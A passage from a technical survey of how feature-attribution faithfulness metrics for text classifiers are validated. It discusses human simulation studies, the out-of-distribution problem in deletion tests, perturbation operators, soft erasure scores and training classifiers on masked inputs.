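On film reviews, workers guessed correctly 52% of the time with random highlighting, 80% with LIME at 500 samples, and 85% to 87% with leave-one-out, saliency or LIME at 5,000 samples. The deletion scores ranked the methods in nearly the same order. They matched workers' accuracy less closely on the newsgroup messages, where leave-one-out had about half the switching point of LIME at 500 samples (0.27 against 0.53), but workers guessed correctly 74% of the time with either method.

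The wrong predictions were the most informative, because workers could not guess them just by classifying the text correctly themselves. With ten random words highlighted, workers guessed the network's prediction for only 36% of the positive reviews that the network had misclassified as negative. Leave-one-out highlighting raised this to 78%. But for correct predictions of one of the two newsgroups, leave-one-out did no better than random highlighting (65% against 66%).

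Nguyen then correlated each explanation's two deletion scores with the share of workers who guessed correctly. If the scores and the guesses agree, the correlation should be negative for the switching point and positive for AOPC.

| Network's prediction | Switching point, films | AOPC, films | Switching point, newsgroups | AOPC, newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | −0.144 | 0.156 | 0.134 | −0.161 |
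| False negative | −0.283 | 0.367 | −0.181 | 0.343 |
| True negative | −0.195 | 0.153 | −0.203 | −0.027 |
| False positive | −0.076 | 0.290 | −0.076 | 0.172 |

Nguyen calls the correlations moderate, though most are below 0.3. With five workers per explanation, the share of correct guesses is a coarse measure, which tends to weaken any correlation.

For true positives in the newsgroups, explanations with better scores went with worse guesses, so both signs are the reverse of what Nguyen expected. Nguyen suggests that the network relied on accidental features of the messages, which confused the workers. For example, the network confidently assigned one message from the atheism group to Christianity. The highlighted words included "thank", "seminary", "question" and "proofs", all of which were more common in the Christianity group, and the switching point was low. But the message was plainly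 from an atheist, and the workers guessed "atheism".

The network's confidence may also explain the reversal. Confident predictions get worse deletion scores but are easier for people to guess. On the newsgroup messages, the correlation between the network's confidence and the workers' accuracy was 0.24. Together, these two effects would push the correlations towards the reversed signs even if the highlighted words made perfect sense.

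Nguyen used a regression on the film data to separate confidence from explanation quality. Among predictions of the same type and confidence, a switching point 0.1 lower was associated with 3.7 percentage points more correct guesses, and an AOPC 0.1 higher with 5.4 points more. Both effects were statistically significant, so confidence alone does not explain the relationship on film reviews. The effects were weaker in the newsgroup data. However, the regressions explained only 18% and 13% of the variation in the workers' accuracy. They also included the random explanations, so some of the effect may come from telling real explanations from random ones, which is easier than telling good ones from slightly better ones.

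In a final experiment, Nguyen took saliency's top ten words for each film review and replaced two, four, six or eight of them with random words. The average AOPC fell from 0.263 to 0.204, 0.149, 0.085 and 0.041. For positive reviews that the network had classified correctly, the workers' accuracy fell from 94% to 90%, 82%, 80% and 74%. For negative reviews that it had misclassified as positive, their accuracy fell from 82% to 74%, 72%, 71% and 63%.

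This is the study's strongest evidence that the scores track something people can use, because the reviews, the network and the attribution method stayed the same. But people's accuracy did not fall in proportion to AOPC. Between two and six replaced words, AOPC fell by more than half, while people's accuracy on those misclassified negative reviews fell by less than three points.

### What a correct guess shows

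To guess correctly from an accurate explanation, a person must also connect the highlighted words with the right class. In one review that the network misclassified as positive, leave-one-out highlighted "quentin" and "clint", and most workers guessed wrong. The explanation may have been faithful, but the workers could not have known that the network associated those names with positive reviews.

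Such words can also occur in models trained on large datasets. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained logistic regressions on 200,000 Amazon reviews per product category. They found that "problems" counted towards a positive rating and "fit" towards a negative one. Customers mention fit mainly when a car part did *not* fit. These weights are part of the model, so highlighting "fit" as evidence for a negative prediction is faithful, and deleting it would lower the model's confidence. A reader who sees only the highlighting would probably take "fit" as evidence for a positive prediction.

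Nguyen had suggested showing how often each word occurs in each class, and Qu and colleagues tested this and other ideas with 300 participants. Participants who saw only the frequencies could correctly judge which class a word supported, but they did not find the display understandable, helpful or trustworthy. Participants did best when they also saw example reviews or common phrases containing the word.

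People may also misread the highlighting itself. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) reports that word length, sentence length and repeated exposure to explanations all change how important people think a highlighted word is. So a guess can be wrong even if the attributions are right and the words are ordinary.

An unfaithful explanation can also lead people to guess correctly. For example, a program could highlight cheerful words whenever the network's output is "positive" and gloomy words whenever it is "negative". For this reason, Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, object to studies that show people explanations of the same texts whose predictions they have to guess, and they name Nguyen's as an example. They also object that no earlier study measured how well people guess without an explanation. Random highlighting is not quite the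 same control, because it may mislead people who would have guessed better from the plain text.

Researchers disagree about whether forward simulation measures faithfulness. Although they object to human judges, Jacovi and Goldberg list it among the methods for checking faithfulness because it turns an explanation into a decision that one can compare with the model's. *The Explanation Game* (2020) has a "layperson", either a person or a program, recover a classifier's decision from a few extracted words, and treats success as a measure of *plausibility*. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats predictability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor is a human or a language model.

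Agreement with human guesses gives some support to deletion scores when the model relies on words that people also associate with the class, as it often does in film reviews. When the scores and guesses disagree, the scores may be wrong, or the model may be using words that people don't expect. So the reversed correlation in the newsgroups can't count as a failure of AOPC without further evidence about the network.

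### Later studies with people

*Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) showed people only the three words or phrases that a method ranked highest and asked them to guess the document's class. Scores ranged from −1 (confidently wrong) to 1 (confidently right). LIME scored about 0.7 on both product reviews and scientific abstracts. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.13 and 0.26 with single words, and on misclassified product reviews it was no better than chance.

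They believe LIME did well because it looks for words whose absence lowers the predicted probability. A deletion test also rewards finding such words. But when people had to use the explanations to pick the better of two product-review classifiers, no method, including LIME, was significantly better than random words.

In their version of forward simulation, Hase and Bansal tested students on texts that had not been explained. Students first predicted a model's outputs on new inputs, then studied the earlier examples again with explanations added, and predicted once more. In a second test, students saw a text with an explanation and predicted the model's output for an edited version of it. The researchers balanced the model's right and wrong predictions so that guessing the true label would not help.

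Across both tests on film reviews, LIME raised the accuracy of students' guesses by only 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of almost 10 points. No other method clearly helped with text. LIME could still have a useful effect given that margin, but the large gains in Nguyen's study may be partly because highlighted words easily give away the prediction for the text that contains them. The students' ratings of explanations did not predict whether they would guess correctly.

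A perfectly faithful explanation may not help people predict new cases either. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) used classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, a task on which people do only slightly better than chance. Participants who had studied a logistic regression's actual coefficients correctly predicted its output on new reviews 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for those who saw no explanation. The coefficients did help participants edit new reviews to lower the classifier's confidence, which fell by 8.9 points on average, compared with 5.9 points for those who saw no explanation.

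LIME and integrated gradients did not help participants with this editing task when the classifier was based on BERT. The coefficients of a linear model that imitated BERT did help, although they describe general tendencies rather than the reasons for any single prediction. Arora and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had shown any automated metric to correlate with a human measure of explanation quality, so they evidently did not count Nguyen's correlations.

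The direct comparisons since then use images. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), 1,150 participants studied a classifier's predictions with or without heatmaps, then predicted its output on new images shown without heatmaps. The heatmaps helped in two of the three tasks. A method's deletion score was a poor guide to how much it helped, and some of the highest-scoring methods were among the least useful. The comparison covers six attribution methods on those two tasks, which is too few points to establish the negative relationship that Colin and colleagues suspect, but enough to make a strong positive one unlikely.

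In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, Biessmann and Refiano (2021) hid all but the highest-ranked 5% to 60% of the pixels in photographs of happy and angry faces. Their 62 participants did consistently best with one of three attribution methods, but no method stood out in the classifier's accuracy on the same images. The participants were judging the expression, however, so the result mainly shows that people and the classifier need different pixels to recognise a smile.

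*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) found a similar gap for scores that measure whether a heatmap covers the right object. These scores had a correlation of at most 0.22 with the accuracy of people who used the heatmaps.

All of these comparisons depend on explanations whose true accuracy nobody knows. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using a simulated AI that sorted wavy curves by whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch. After 20 practice trials, 200 participants predicted the AI's decisions with average accuracies of 69%, 63%, 54% and 53%, respectively, where chance was 50%.

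Participants did clearly worse when heatmap quality fell from 100% to 70%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, and there was no meaningful difference between 70% and 55%. Even with a perfect heatmap, only 23 of 51 participants reached 80% accuracy, and 11 of those 23 could not say what the AI was detecting. The decline was more abrupt than in Nguyen's noise experiment, perhaps because the film reviews used there still gave people useful information when the highlighting was poor.

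Baer and colleagues did not use deletion scores, because they could not have set them to chosen levels. Their study concerns curves rather than text, but it suggests that a real difference in accuracy between two explanations can have no effect on people, either because it is too small or because both explanations are already too inaccurate to be useful. In those cases, human guesses would not confirm a difference in AOPC even if AOPC had measured it correctly.

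Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now ask large language models to guess the classifier's output instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulators can bypass the explanations. If a model makes its guesses from the text alone, even accurate guesses provide no evidence about the highlighted words.

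## Experiments on the unnatural inputs that deletion creates

A deletion test runs a classifier on texts with words missing. Bastings and Filippova warned that these texts may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, used photographs to show how much unfamiliar inputs alone can reduce a model's performance.

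One experiment replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant colour. A network trained on intact photographs classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly, but only 0.5% of the damaged ones. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53% on the damaged ones. The remaining pixels therefore held most of the information needed for classification, and the first network did badly mainly because it could not use them.

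The objection can be written as a sum. With p(0) and p(k) as before, let q(k) be the probability that the model would give if it had learned to handle texts with those k tokens missing. Then

p(0) − p(k) = [p(0) − q(k)] + [q(k) − p(k)]

A tester measures only the left-hand side. The first bracket is the effect of losing evidence, and the second is the effect of unfamiliarity, which can be positive or negative.

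The unfamiliarity of inputs with deleted tokens probably affects some rankings more than others at a given step, because removing a verb usually makes a sentence ungrammatical, while removing an adjective often doesn't. The effect therefore probably doesn't cancel out when two attribution methods are compared. Even a uniform effect can make the methods hard to distinguish if it is large, because all rankings get nearly the same score when removing any few tokens takes the probability close to its minimum.

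Nguyen's check against logistic regression could not have revealed this problem, because such a model is indifferent to how strange the remaining text is.

Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial dataset to show that unfamiliar inputs can make a bad ranking look good. Only four of its 16 features carried information about the class, but all 16 contained a shared noise term. They fitted a linear model, then deleted the 12 uninformative features first, which they regard as the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly, as it would with a good ranking.

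This example is less convincing than the photographs. Suppose one feature is signal plus noise and another is the same noise alone. The best linear model subtracts the second from the first. The noise feature doesn't help predict the class by itself, but deleting it ruins the prediction because the model uses it. A test of faithfulness should record that. The "correct" ranking in the artificial dataset reflects which features are informative in the data, not which ones the model uses.

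### Texts that look odd to people

A weaker complaint about deletion is that the shortened texts look like nonsense. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) found that a model can keep its original prediction even when the shortened text is nonsensical. They repeatedly removed the *least* important word from an input for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. To find the shortest result, they used beam search, which tries several orders of removal at once and keeps only the best few at each step.

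They tried this on questions about a passage (the SQuAD dataset), questions about an image (VQA), and sentence pairs for which the model must predict whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI). They shortened only the question or the second sentence, leaving about two words on average.

One passage told how Nikola Tesla spent John Jacob Astor's money on experiments in Colorado Springs. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to "did", the model's confidence in the right answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The sufficiency of the word "did" is therefore −0.13, an excellent score. People's F1 score on SQuAD fell from 81 to 32 with the shortened questions. They preferred these questions over versions with the same number of words removed at random only 54% of the time.

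Some of the models' predictions may have been reasonable, because the passage or image was still complete and a model can sometimes guess the answer without the question, as Ju and colleagues found on RACE. An SNLI example is harder to justify. The first sentence described a man and woman dancing in the street, and the second was reduced to "dancing", but the model still predicted a contradiction with a confidence of 0.71.

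Feng and colleagues attribute such cases to overconfidence. Training rewards a model for confident predictions on real examples but doesn't teach it to be uncertain about nonsensical inputs.

So whether a text looks odd to people is a poor guide to the size or direction of the unfamiliarity effect. However, Feng and colleagues chose their deletions to preserve the prediction, so their examples do not show what unfamiliarity does on average. A deletion test can also be right about a model that behaves absurdly. In the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the first word they deleted was "Broncos". The passage mentioned two teams, so a good model would need that word to tell them apart. This model's confidence hardly changed without it, so a test that gives "Broncos" a low importance describes the model correctly.

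### Did the removal cause the drop?

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject the objection as Hooker and colleagues stated it. They argue that for one fixed model, the cause of a drop in confidence is clear, because the tester changed only the input. The quantity q(k) belongs to a different model with different training data, so the two bracketed terms do not describe two causes within the model under test.

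Hase and colleagues give another reason to avoid unfamiliar inputs. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data about the words in the input. On inputs unlike its training data, the model's output depends heavily on factors that the data did not determine, such as the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. It also depends on the model's prior, roughly the predictions it tends to make before learning from data. Hase and colleagues use Jacovi and Goldberg's term *socially misaligned* for an explanation that conveys something other than what people take it to convey.

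One example is a BERT classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain a prediction, a tester replaces the word with a mask token, which becomes the model's entire input. The training data contained no such input, yet every explanation depends on the model's output for it.

For example, suppose that two training runs with different seeds produce models that make the same predictions for every word in the dictionary. Both give "terrific" a probability of 0.98 for "positive" and "dreadful" a probability of 0.98 for "negative". Given only the mask token, the first model returns 0.50 for "positive" and the second returns 0.90. Replacing "terrific" with the mask token then lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.48 in the first model and 0.08 in the second. Replacing "dreadful" lowers the probability of "negative" by 0.48 in the first and 0.88 in the second.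 These scores suggest that the second model relies far more on negative words, even though the two models make the same predictions for every word.

Seeds also affect predictions on ordinary texts, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge, but the training data limit how far two models can diverge on those texts. A lean towards "positive" distorts the scores of individual words and makes scores hard to compare between models. It matters less when comparing two attribution methods on the same model, because both rankings end at the same empty text. The lean is a real property of the deployed model, but a reader who sees "terrific" in pale highlighting will attribute the low score to the word rather than to the lean.

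*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of a stated family of changes to the input and the model's training included inputs with those changes. By this definition, no ranking can be faithful under deletion for a classifier trained only on whole texts, however well the ranking predicts the drops. The definition usefully ties every claim of faithfulness to specific changes, but testers cannot use it to decide which of two rankings better describes an existing classifier.

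### Five ways of removing the same tokens

If some unfamiliarity is unavoidable, a tester can still look for the perturbation operator that causes the least. Hase and colleagues compared five operators. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, with ten random seeds each on SNLI and on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, using the same selection for every operator, and measured how far accuracy fell.

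The two operators that did the least damage were hiding tokens from attention and replacing them with mask tokens. The better of these two beat the third-best operator by up to 1.6 points for BERT on SNLI, 2.4 for BERT on SST-2, 4.7 for RoBERTa on SST-2 and 5.5 for RoBERTa on SNLI. Zero embeddings were up to 10.45 points worse than mask tokens. Marginalising, which averages the model's predictions over likely substitutes for the missing words, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best operator.

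Plain deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than hiding tokens from attention for RoBERTa on SST-2. Both operators withhold the removed tokens completely, but deletion also shifts the positions of later words, which can be enough to change a prediction.

Mask tokens may do well because BERT and RoBERTa see many of them during pretraining, before they learn a particular task. The advantage does not extend to every model. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared an explanation's selected tokens with random selections of the same size and defined the win rate as the share of random selections that the explanation beat. For GPT-2, attention weights had a win rate of 60% when tokens were deleted and 13% when they were replaced with unknown-word or padding tokens. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that such replacements produce degenerate outputs in models that, like GPT-2, learn by predicting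 the next word.

### Accuracy as a measure of unfamiliarity

Like Saifullah and colleagues, Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a proxy for how unfamiliar the inputs are. The proxy works only if every operator removes the same information and adds none.

Marginalising breaks this condition because it adds words. If a language model rewrites 80% of a review, the classifier may give the wrong label because the new text supports that label, not because the text is strange.

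In theory, averaging over many substitutes should solve this, because a language model with correct probabilities and an accurate classifier would together give the best prediction that the remaining words allow. Hase and colleagues sampled only ten completions per text, but 25, 50 and 100 did no better in their preliminary tests. A more likely reason for marginalising's poor result is that BERT had too little context to fill in most of a sentence sensibly. Either way, the result does not show that the completed sentences were unfamiliar to the classifier.

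Accuracy also doesn't measure confidence, which AOPC depends on. If an operator pushes every damaged review towards "positive", accuracy falls only on the negative reviews, so the average fall may look modest. But AOPC will be too high for every review the model classified as negative and too low for every review it classified as positive. Accuracy can also stay the same on very strange inputs, as it did by design for Feng and colleagues' one-word and two-word inputs.

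When the operator adds no words, a large fall in accuracy is therefore good evidence that the altered inputs disturb the model. A small fall is weaker evidence that the inputs are familiar to it. The comparison supports using mask tokens and attention masking rather than zero embeddings for models like BERT, but it does not establish how marginalising ranks against these operators.

### Filling the gaps with likely words

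Marginalising appeals to many researchers because it leaves the classifier unchanged and gives it complete sentences. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) uses it to score single words. The procedure puts a mask token in place of the word, and BERT then estimates how likely each word in its vocabulary is to fill the gap. The classifier reads the sentence once with each candidate whose likelihood exceeds a threshold. Its output without the original word is the weighted average

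p(class | rest) = Σ p(class | rest, w) × p(w | rest)

where the sum runs over the candidate words w.

Suppose the classifier gives "Martin can be hilarious" a probability of 0.95 for "positive". As replacements for "hilarious", BERT gives "funny" a likelihood of 0.5, "difficult" 0.3 and "annoying" 0.2, and the classifier gives the three resulting sentences probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The weighted average is 0.45 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.53, so removing "hilarious" lowers the probability by 0.42.

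With marginalisation, the drop depends on how predictable the word is as well as on how the classifier uses it. If the context makes "hilarious" almost certain, BERT puts it back and the drop is close to zero, even if the classifier relied on that word alone. Marginalising measures the information a word adds to its context. Some users may want to know that, but an explanation that correctly highlights "hilarious" would get a bad score.

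Another obstacle to marginalising is the computation it takes. With ten missing words, the number of possible completions is the vocabulary size raised to the tenth power, so testers have to sample. Hase and colleagues found that even with ten samples, marginalising was more than ten times slower than the other operators.

Basu and Chakraborty use less computation by filling the gaps with tokens from other texts in the dataset, excluding words that indicate a label. This keeps the text at its original length but does not produce natural sentences. In their example, "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" becomes "gorgeous a seductive an".

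### Erasing words by degrees

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, propose soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. These erase part of every token, by an amount that depends on its attribution, instead of removing whole tokens. Both metrics treat the attribution a as a probability between 0 and 1. Soft comprehensiveness sets each number in the token's embedding to zero with probability a, while soft sufficiency keeps each number with probability a. An important token with an attribution of 0.8 therefore loses about 80% of its numbers under soft comprehensiveness and about 20% under soft sufficiency.

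Let d be the drop in the probability of the predicted class after this partial erasure, and D the drop when every embedding is zero. Zhao and Aletras count negative drops as zero. Their formulas then reduce to

soft comprehensiveness = d / D

soft sufficiency = 1 − d / D

where d comes from a different erasure in each case. Unlike DeYoung and colleagues' sufficiency, this one is better when it is *higher*.

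Unlike AOPC, the soft scores use the sizes of the attributions, and they need no cut-off for how many tokens count as important. To test whether they work better, Zhao and Aletras used an existing measure called diagnosticity, the share of cases in which a score rates a real explanation higher than random attributions for the same text. They tested five attribution methods on sentiment (SST), news topics (AG News), medical trials (Evidence Inference) and reading comprehension (MultiRC).

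| Dataset | Comprehensiveness | Soft comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.409 | 0.431 | 0.384 | 0.467 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.315 | 0.628 | 0.344 | 0.560 |
| AG News | 0.416 | 0.649 | 0.385 | 0.294 |
| MultiRC | 0.434 | 0.406 | 0.282 | 0.527 |
| Average | 0.394 | 0.529 | 0.349 | 0.462 |

The soft versions did better on average, though soft sufficiency did worse on AG News and soft comprehensiveness did worse on MultiRC. More strikingly, three of the four averages are below one half, the rate expected from choosing at random. Ties may account for some of this, since a tie does not count as preferring the real explanation. Apart from ties, either the scores were often wrong or the "real" explanations were often no better than random ones, and diagnosticity cannot distinguish the two.

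The formulas also give a perfect score to an explanation that doesn't identify which tokens matter. If every token has an attribution of 1, soft sufficiency keeps the whole text and soft comprehensiveness erases all of it, so the explanation scores 1 on both.

Something similar may have happened with one of Zhao and Aletras's examples, a news story about the American softball team. Ordinary comprehensiveness was almost the same for integrated gradients (0.186) and random attributions (0.194). Integrated gradients scored 0.997 on soft comprehensiveness and 0.962 on soft sufficiency, while the random attributions scored 0.003 and 0.315. Zhao and Aletras credit the soft scores with taking all the tokens into account. But the same pattern would appear if integrated gradients simply produced larger attribution values overall.

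Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this is a serious problem in practice. They tested a later variant of the soft scores, which keeps or zeroes each token's whole embedding at random and measures the change in all the output probabilities. On IMDB film reviews with a Llama model, random attributions kept about 80 words per review and had a soft sufficiency score of 0.132, compared with 18 words and 0.089 for integrated gradients, and 8 words and 0.032 for a method called Value Zeroing. Random attributions beat every established method in the comparison, apparently because they left more of the review in place.

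Huang and Chan's correction raises all of an explanation's attributions to the same power, chosen so that their average equals a fixed target. For example, attributions of 0.64 and 0.04 average 0.34, but their square roots, 0.8 and 0.2, average 0.5. One can then fairly compare the rescaled attributions with those of another explanation that average 0.5. The correction preserves the tokens' ranking and closes the loophole, because the expected number of words kept is now the same for every explanation.

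With the correction, random attributions had the lowest average soft sufficiency on both models that Huang and Chan tested. On soft comprehensiveness, they still beat three of the eight attribution methods on one model and two on the other.

It is doubtful whether partial erasure makes inputs more familiar to the model. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, used the soft scores alongside the ordinary ones for the sake of this familiarity, but diagnosticity does not test whether partial erasure provides it. An embedding with half its numbers erased corresponds to no word. Complete erasure produces the zero embedding, which disturbed BERT much more than mask tokens did in Hase and colleagues' comparison. Huang and Chan acknowledge that their perturbed embeddings may still differ from those of natural text.

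Dividing by D brings back the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because D depends on the model's output for a text of zeros, which is as unfamiliar as the lone mask token. On BoolQ, random attributions had an average soft comprehensiveness of 1.89 for one of Huang and Chan's models. Erasing part of the input thus changed the output almost twice as much as erasing all of it, which is hard to explain as a loss of evidence.

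### How far the operator changes the result

Basu and Chakraborty's larger experiment gives an idea of how often the choice of operator matters for text. Using seven language models and four English datasets, they kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. Comparison with random selections gives some protection against the out-of-distribution problem, because random selections damage the text to the same extent, but not against damage that depends on *which* words are missing.

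The biggest difference was for attention weights in Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human explanations. They beat 86% of random selections with deletion and 43% with filled gaps. For Qwen 2.5 on the same dataset, the operator made almost no difference (77.3% against 77.5%). Basu and Chakraborty's threshold for positive evidence is a win rate of 55%. Changing the operator moved attention weights across that threshold in five of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. In the short-text cases where deletion gave the higher win rate, the median gap was 1.7 points. A tester who uses one operator will usually reach the same verdict as with the other, but cannot tell when the verdicts would differ.

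Deletion usually gave higher win rates than filling the gaps on short texts, but most models had higher win rates with filled gaps on the long IMDB reviews. Llama 3.2's win rate on these reviews was 71% with deletion and 92% with filled gaps. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting 80% of a long review leaves a severely degraded input, whereas filling the gaps preserves its length.

Research on images has found the same sensitivity. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, show photographs in which deleting or blurring random pixels changed the predicted class, although most of the content was still visible. They use an image generator to repaint the highest-ranked regions to look like the model's second-choice class instead, and this changes which attribution method ranks first. Repainting avoids obvious damage but adds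 evidence for that class, much as a likely word can. The result depends partly on how well the generator can paint the class into the available space.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen tested heatmaps for a network that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. This study also uses images, but the network is a transformer, like BERT, so they could hide parts of the scan from its attention. They compared this with painting the same parts black, white or in the scan's darkest shade. The table gives the area *under* the deletion curve for three of their six class-specific methods and for a random order. Lower is better.

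| Order of removal | Black | Darkest shade | White | Hidden from attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

When Poolpol and colleagues painted regions black, the best method was only 0.009 better than a random order, and HiResCAM was slightly worse than random. When they hid the same regions from attention instead, the best methods beat the random order by 0.176. The black and white values they used lie outside the range of intensities in the test scans, so almost any patch in either colour could disrupt the network. A tester who used only black might have concluded that none of the heatmaps was useful.

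These figures give only weak evidence that the operator changes the ranking of methods, a point Poolpol and colleagues also stress. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM swap places, but they are never more than 0.01 apart and their confidence intervals overlap. The test set was also small, at 116 scans, and the network was right on only 57% of them. The operator's effect on the gap between real and random heatmaps is much clearer.

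## Experiments that train models on inputs with missing words

A gentler perturbation operator makes masked texts more like a classifier's training data, but they still differ from it if the classifier was trained only on complete texts. Some researchers therefore include masked texts in the training data and then test explanations of the resulting classifier. Others start with a trained classifier, mask the words an explanation ranks highest throughout the training data, and train a new classifier on the masked texts. Both groups are trying to measure q(k), the probability that a model would give if it had been trained to handle texts with those k tokens missing.

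### Preparing the classifier for masked texts

Hase and colleagues proposed counterfactual training, which changes only the classifier's training batches. For every text in a batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. They choose the tokens at random because computing real attributions can take hundreds or thousands of model runs per text, too many to do during training.

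Across six datasets, the resulting BERT models were on average 0.7 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones on whole texts, but up to 22.9 points more accurate when tokens were removed at random. The large differences between perturbation operators almost disappeared. With 80% of the tokens gone, replacing them with zero embeddings was only 2.23 points worse than hiding them from attention. The operators withhold the same tokens from both kinds of model, so most of the earlier differences probably arose because the inputs were unfamiliar to the ordinary models.

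The table shows comprehensiveness in percentage points for ordinary models and for models trained on inputs with missing words. Each figure is an average over removing 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. Random search, unlike a random ranking, tries many random sets of tokens, typically using up to 1,000 runs of the model per text, and keeps the set with the best score.

| Dataset | Random search, ordinary | Random search, prepared | LIME, ordinary | LIME, prepared | Integrated gradients, ordinary | Integrated gradients, prepared |
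|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87.36 | 84.63 | 82.18 | 75.34 | 34.01 | 43.22 |
| BoolQ | 55.78 | 31.62 | 52.02 | 36.25 | 16.80 | 12.20 |
| Evidence Inference | 42.81 | 26.48 | 47.60 | 33.97 | 26.51 | 20.87 |
| FEVER | 32.47 | 18.84 | 33.86 | 22.06 | 17.81 | 13.69 |
| MultiRC | 35.29 | 22.19 | 39.75 | 28.57 | 15.53 | 11.84 |

On BoolQ, the score for random search fell by 24.16 points when the model was trained on masked texts. The out-of-distribution objection predicts this fall. If the ordinary model lost confidence only because evidence was missing, training on masked texts should have made little difference. Hase and colleagues explain that when inputs are unfamiliar, it is easier to find a set of tokens that sends the model's confidence to 0 or 1.

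Training on texts with missing words limits the drop in a model's confidence when words are removed. Suppose that 60% of the answers in a yes/no dataset are "yes". A model trained on many nearly empty texts learns to give "yes" a probability of about 0.6 when the text contains no useful evidence. Removing the evidence for a "yes" can then lower its probability from 0.95 to about 0.6, and it drops further only if the remaining words favour "no". A model that wasn't trained on nearly empty texts might give "yes" a probability of 0.05 when tested on one.

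The ordinary and prepared models are different models, so unfamiliarity may not account for the whole fall in score. Training a model to classify reviews when often only a tenth of the words remain encourages it to use every available clue. If "funniest" and "hilarious" duplicate each other, the model will learn to classify the review with either, and removing one will lower its confidence only slightly. The lower score would then correctly describe the new model. On SNLI, integrated gradients scored higher on the prepared model, so unfamiliarity doesn't inflate every score.

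For someone choosing between attribution methods, their ranking matters more than their absolute scores. LIME beat integrated gradients on all five datasets in the table, on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency and with both kinds of model, but its lead was smaller with the prepared model in all ten comparisons. On BoolQ, random search was almost 4 points ahead of LIME with the ordinary model and almost 5 points behind it with the prepared one. The margins of error are around 3 to 4 points, so this reversal is only suggestive. In these experiments, unfamiliar inputs exaggerated LIME's lead over integrated gradients without changing their order, and may have changed whether LIME or random search did better on BoolQ.

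### Classifiers designed for deletion tests

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) try to train a classifier that can handle any amount of masking. RoBERTa's pretraining puts mask tokens at only about 15% of positions, and the model may lose the ability to handle them when fine-tuned only on whole texts. The researchers therefore leave half of each training batch whole and mask the other half. For each text in the masked half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and replace about that share of the tokens with mask tokens.

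They fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa on 16 datasets in this way. Performance on whole texts did not drop, but the models needed more passes through the data, and the larger one sometimes failed to converge on two synthetic datasets.

When every token is masked, only the length of the text remains, so a model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. Ordinarily fine-tuned models did worse than this baseline. This is strong evidence of an out-of-distribution problem, because missing information alone would not push a model below the baseline. Models with masked fine-tuning reached the expected level.

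A model that works well on randomly masked text might still work poorly on text masked according to an explanation. There are 1,140 ways to mask three tokens of a 20-token sentence, and random masking will rarely pick exactly the three that carry the sentiment. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar therefore used a statistical test called MaSF. They recorded the model's internal activations on randomly masked texts, then calculated how extreme the activations were on texts masked according to each attribution method. These texts passed the test consistently only for models that had undergone masked fine-tuning.

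Passing the test does not prove that the inputs are familiar to the models, as the paper acknowledges, because a pass only means that the test found no difference. The test also flagged fully masked texts in a few datasets, although the models performed as expected on them.

To score an attribution method, they mask the top 10% of tokens, compute new attributions for the masked text, mask another 10%, and continue until every token is masked. At each step, they measure the model's performance against the true labels instead of its confidence in the predicted class. They then compare the curve with one for random masking:

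RACU = (area between the random curve and the explanation's curve) / (area between the random curve and the fully masked level)

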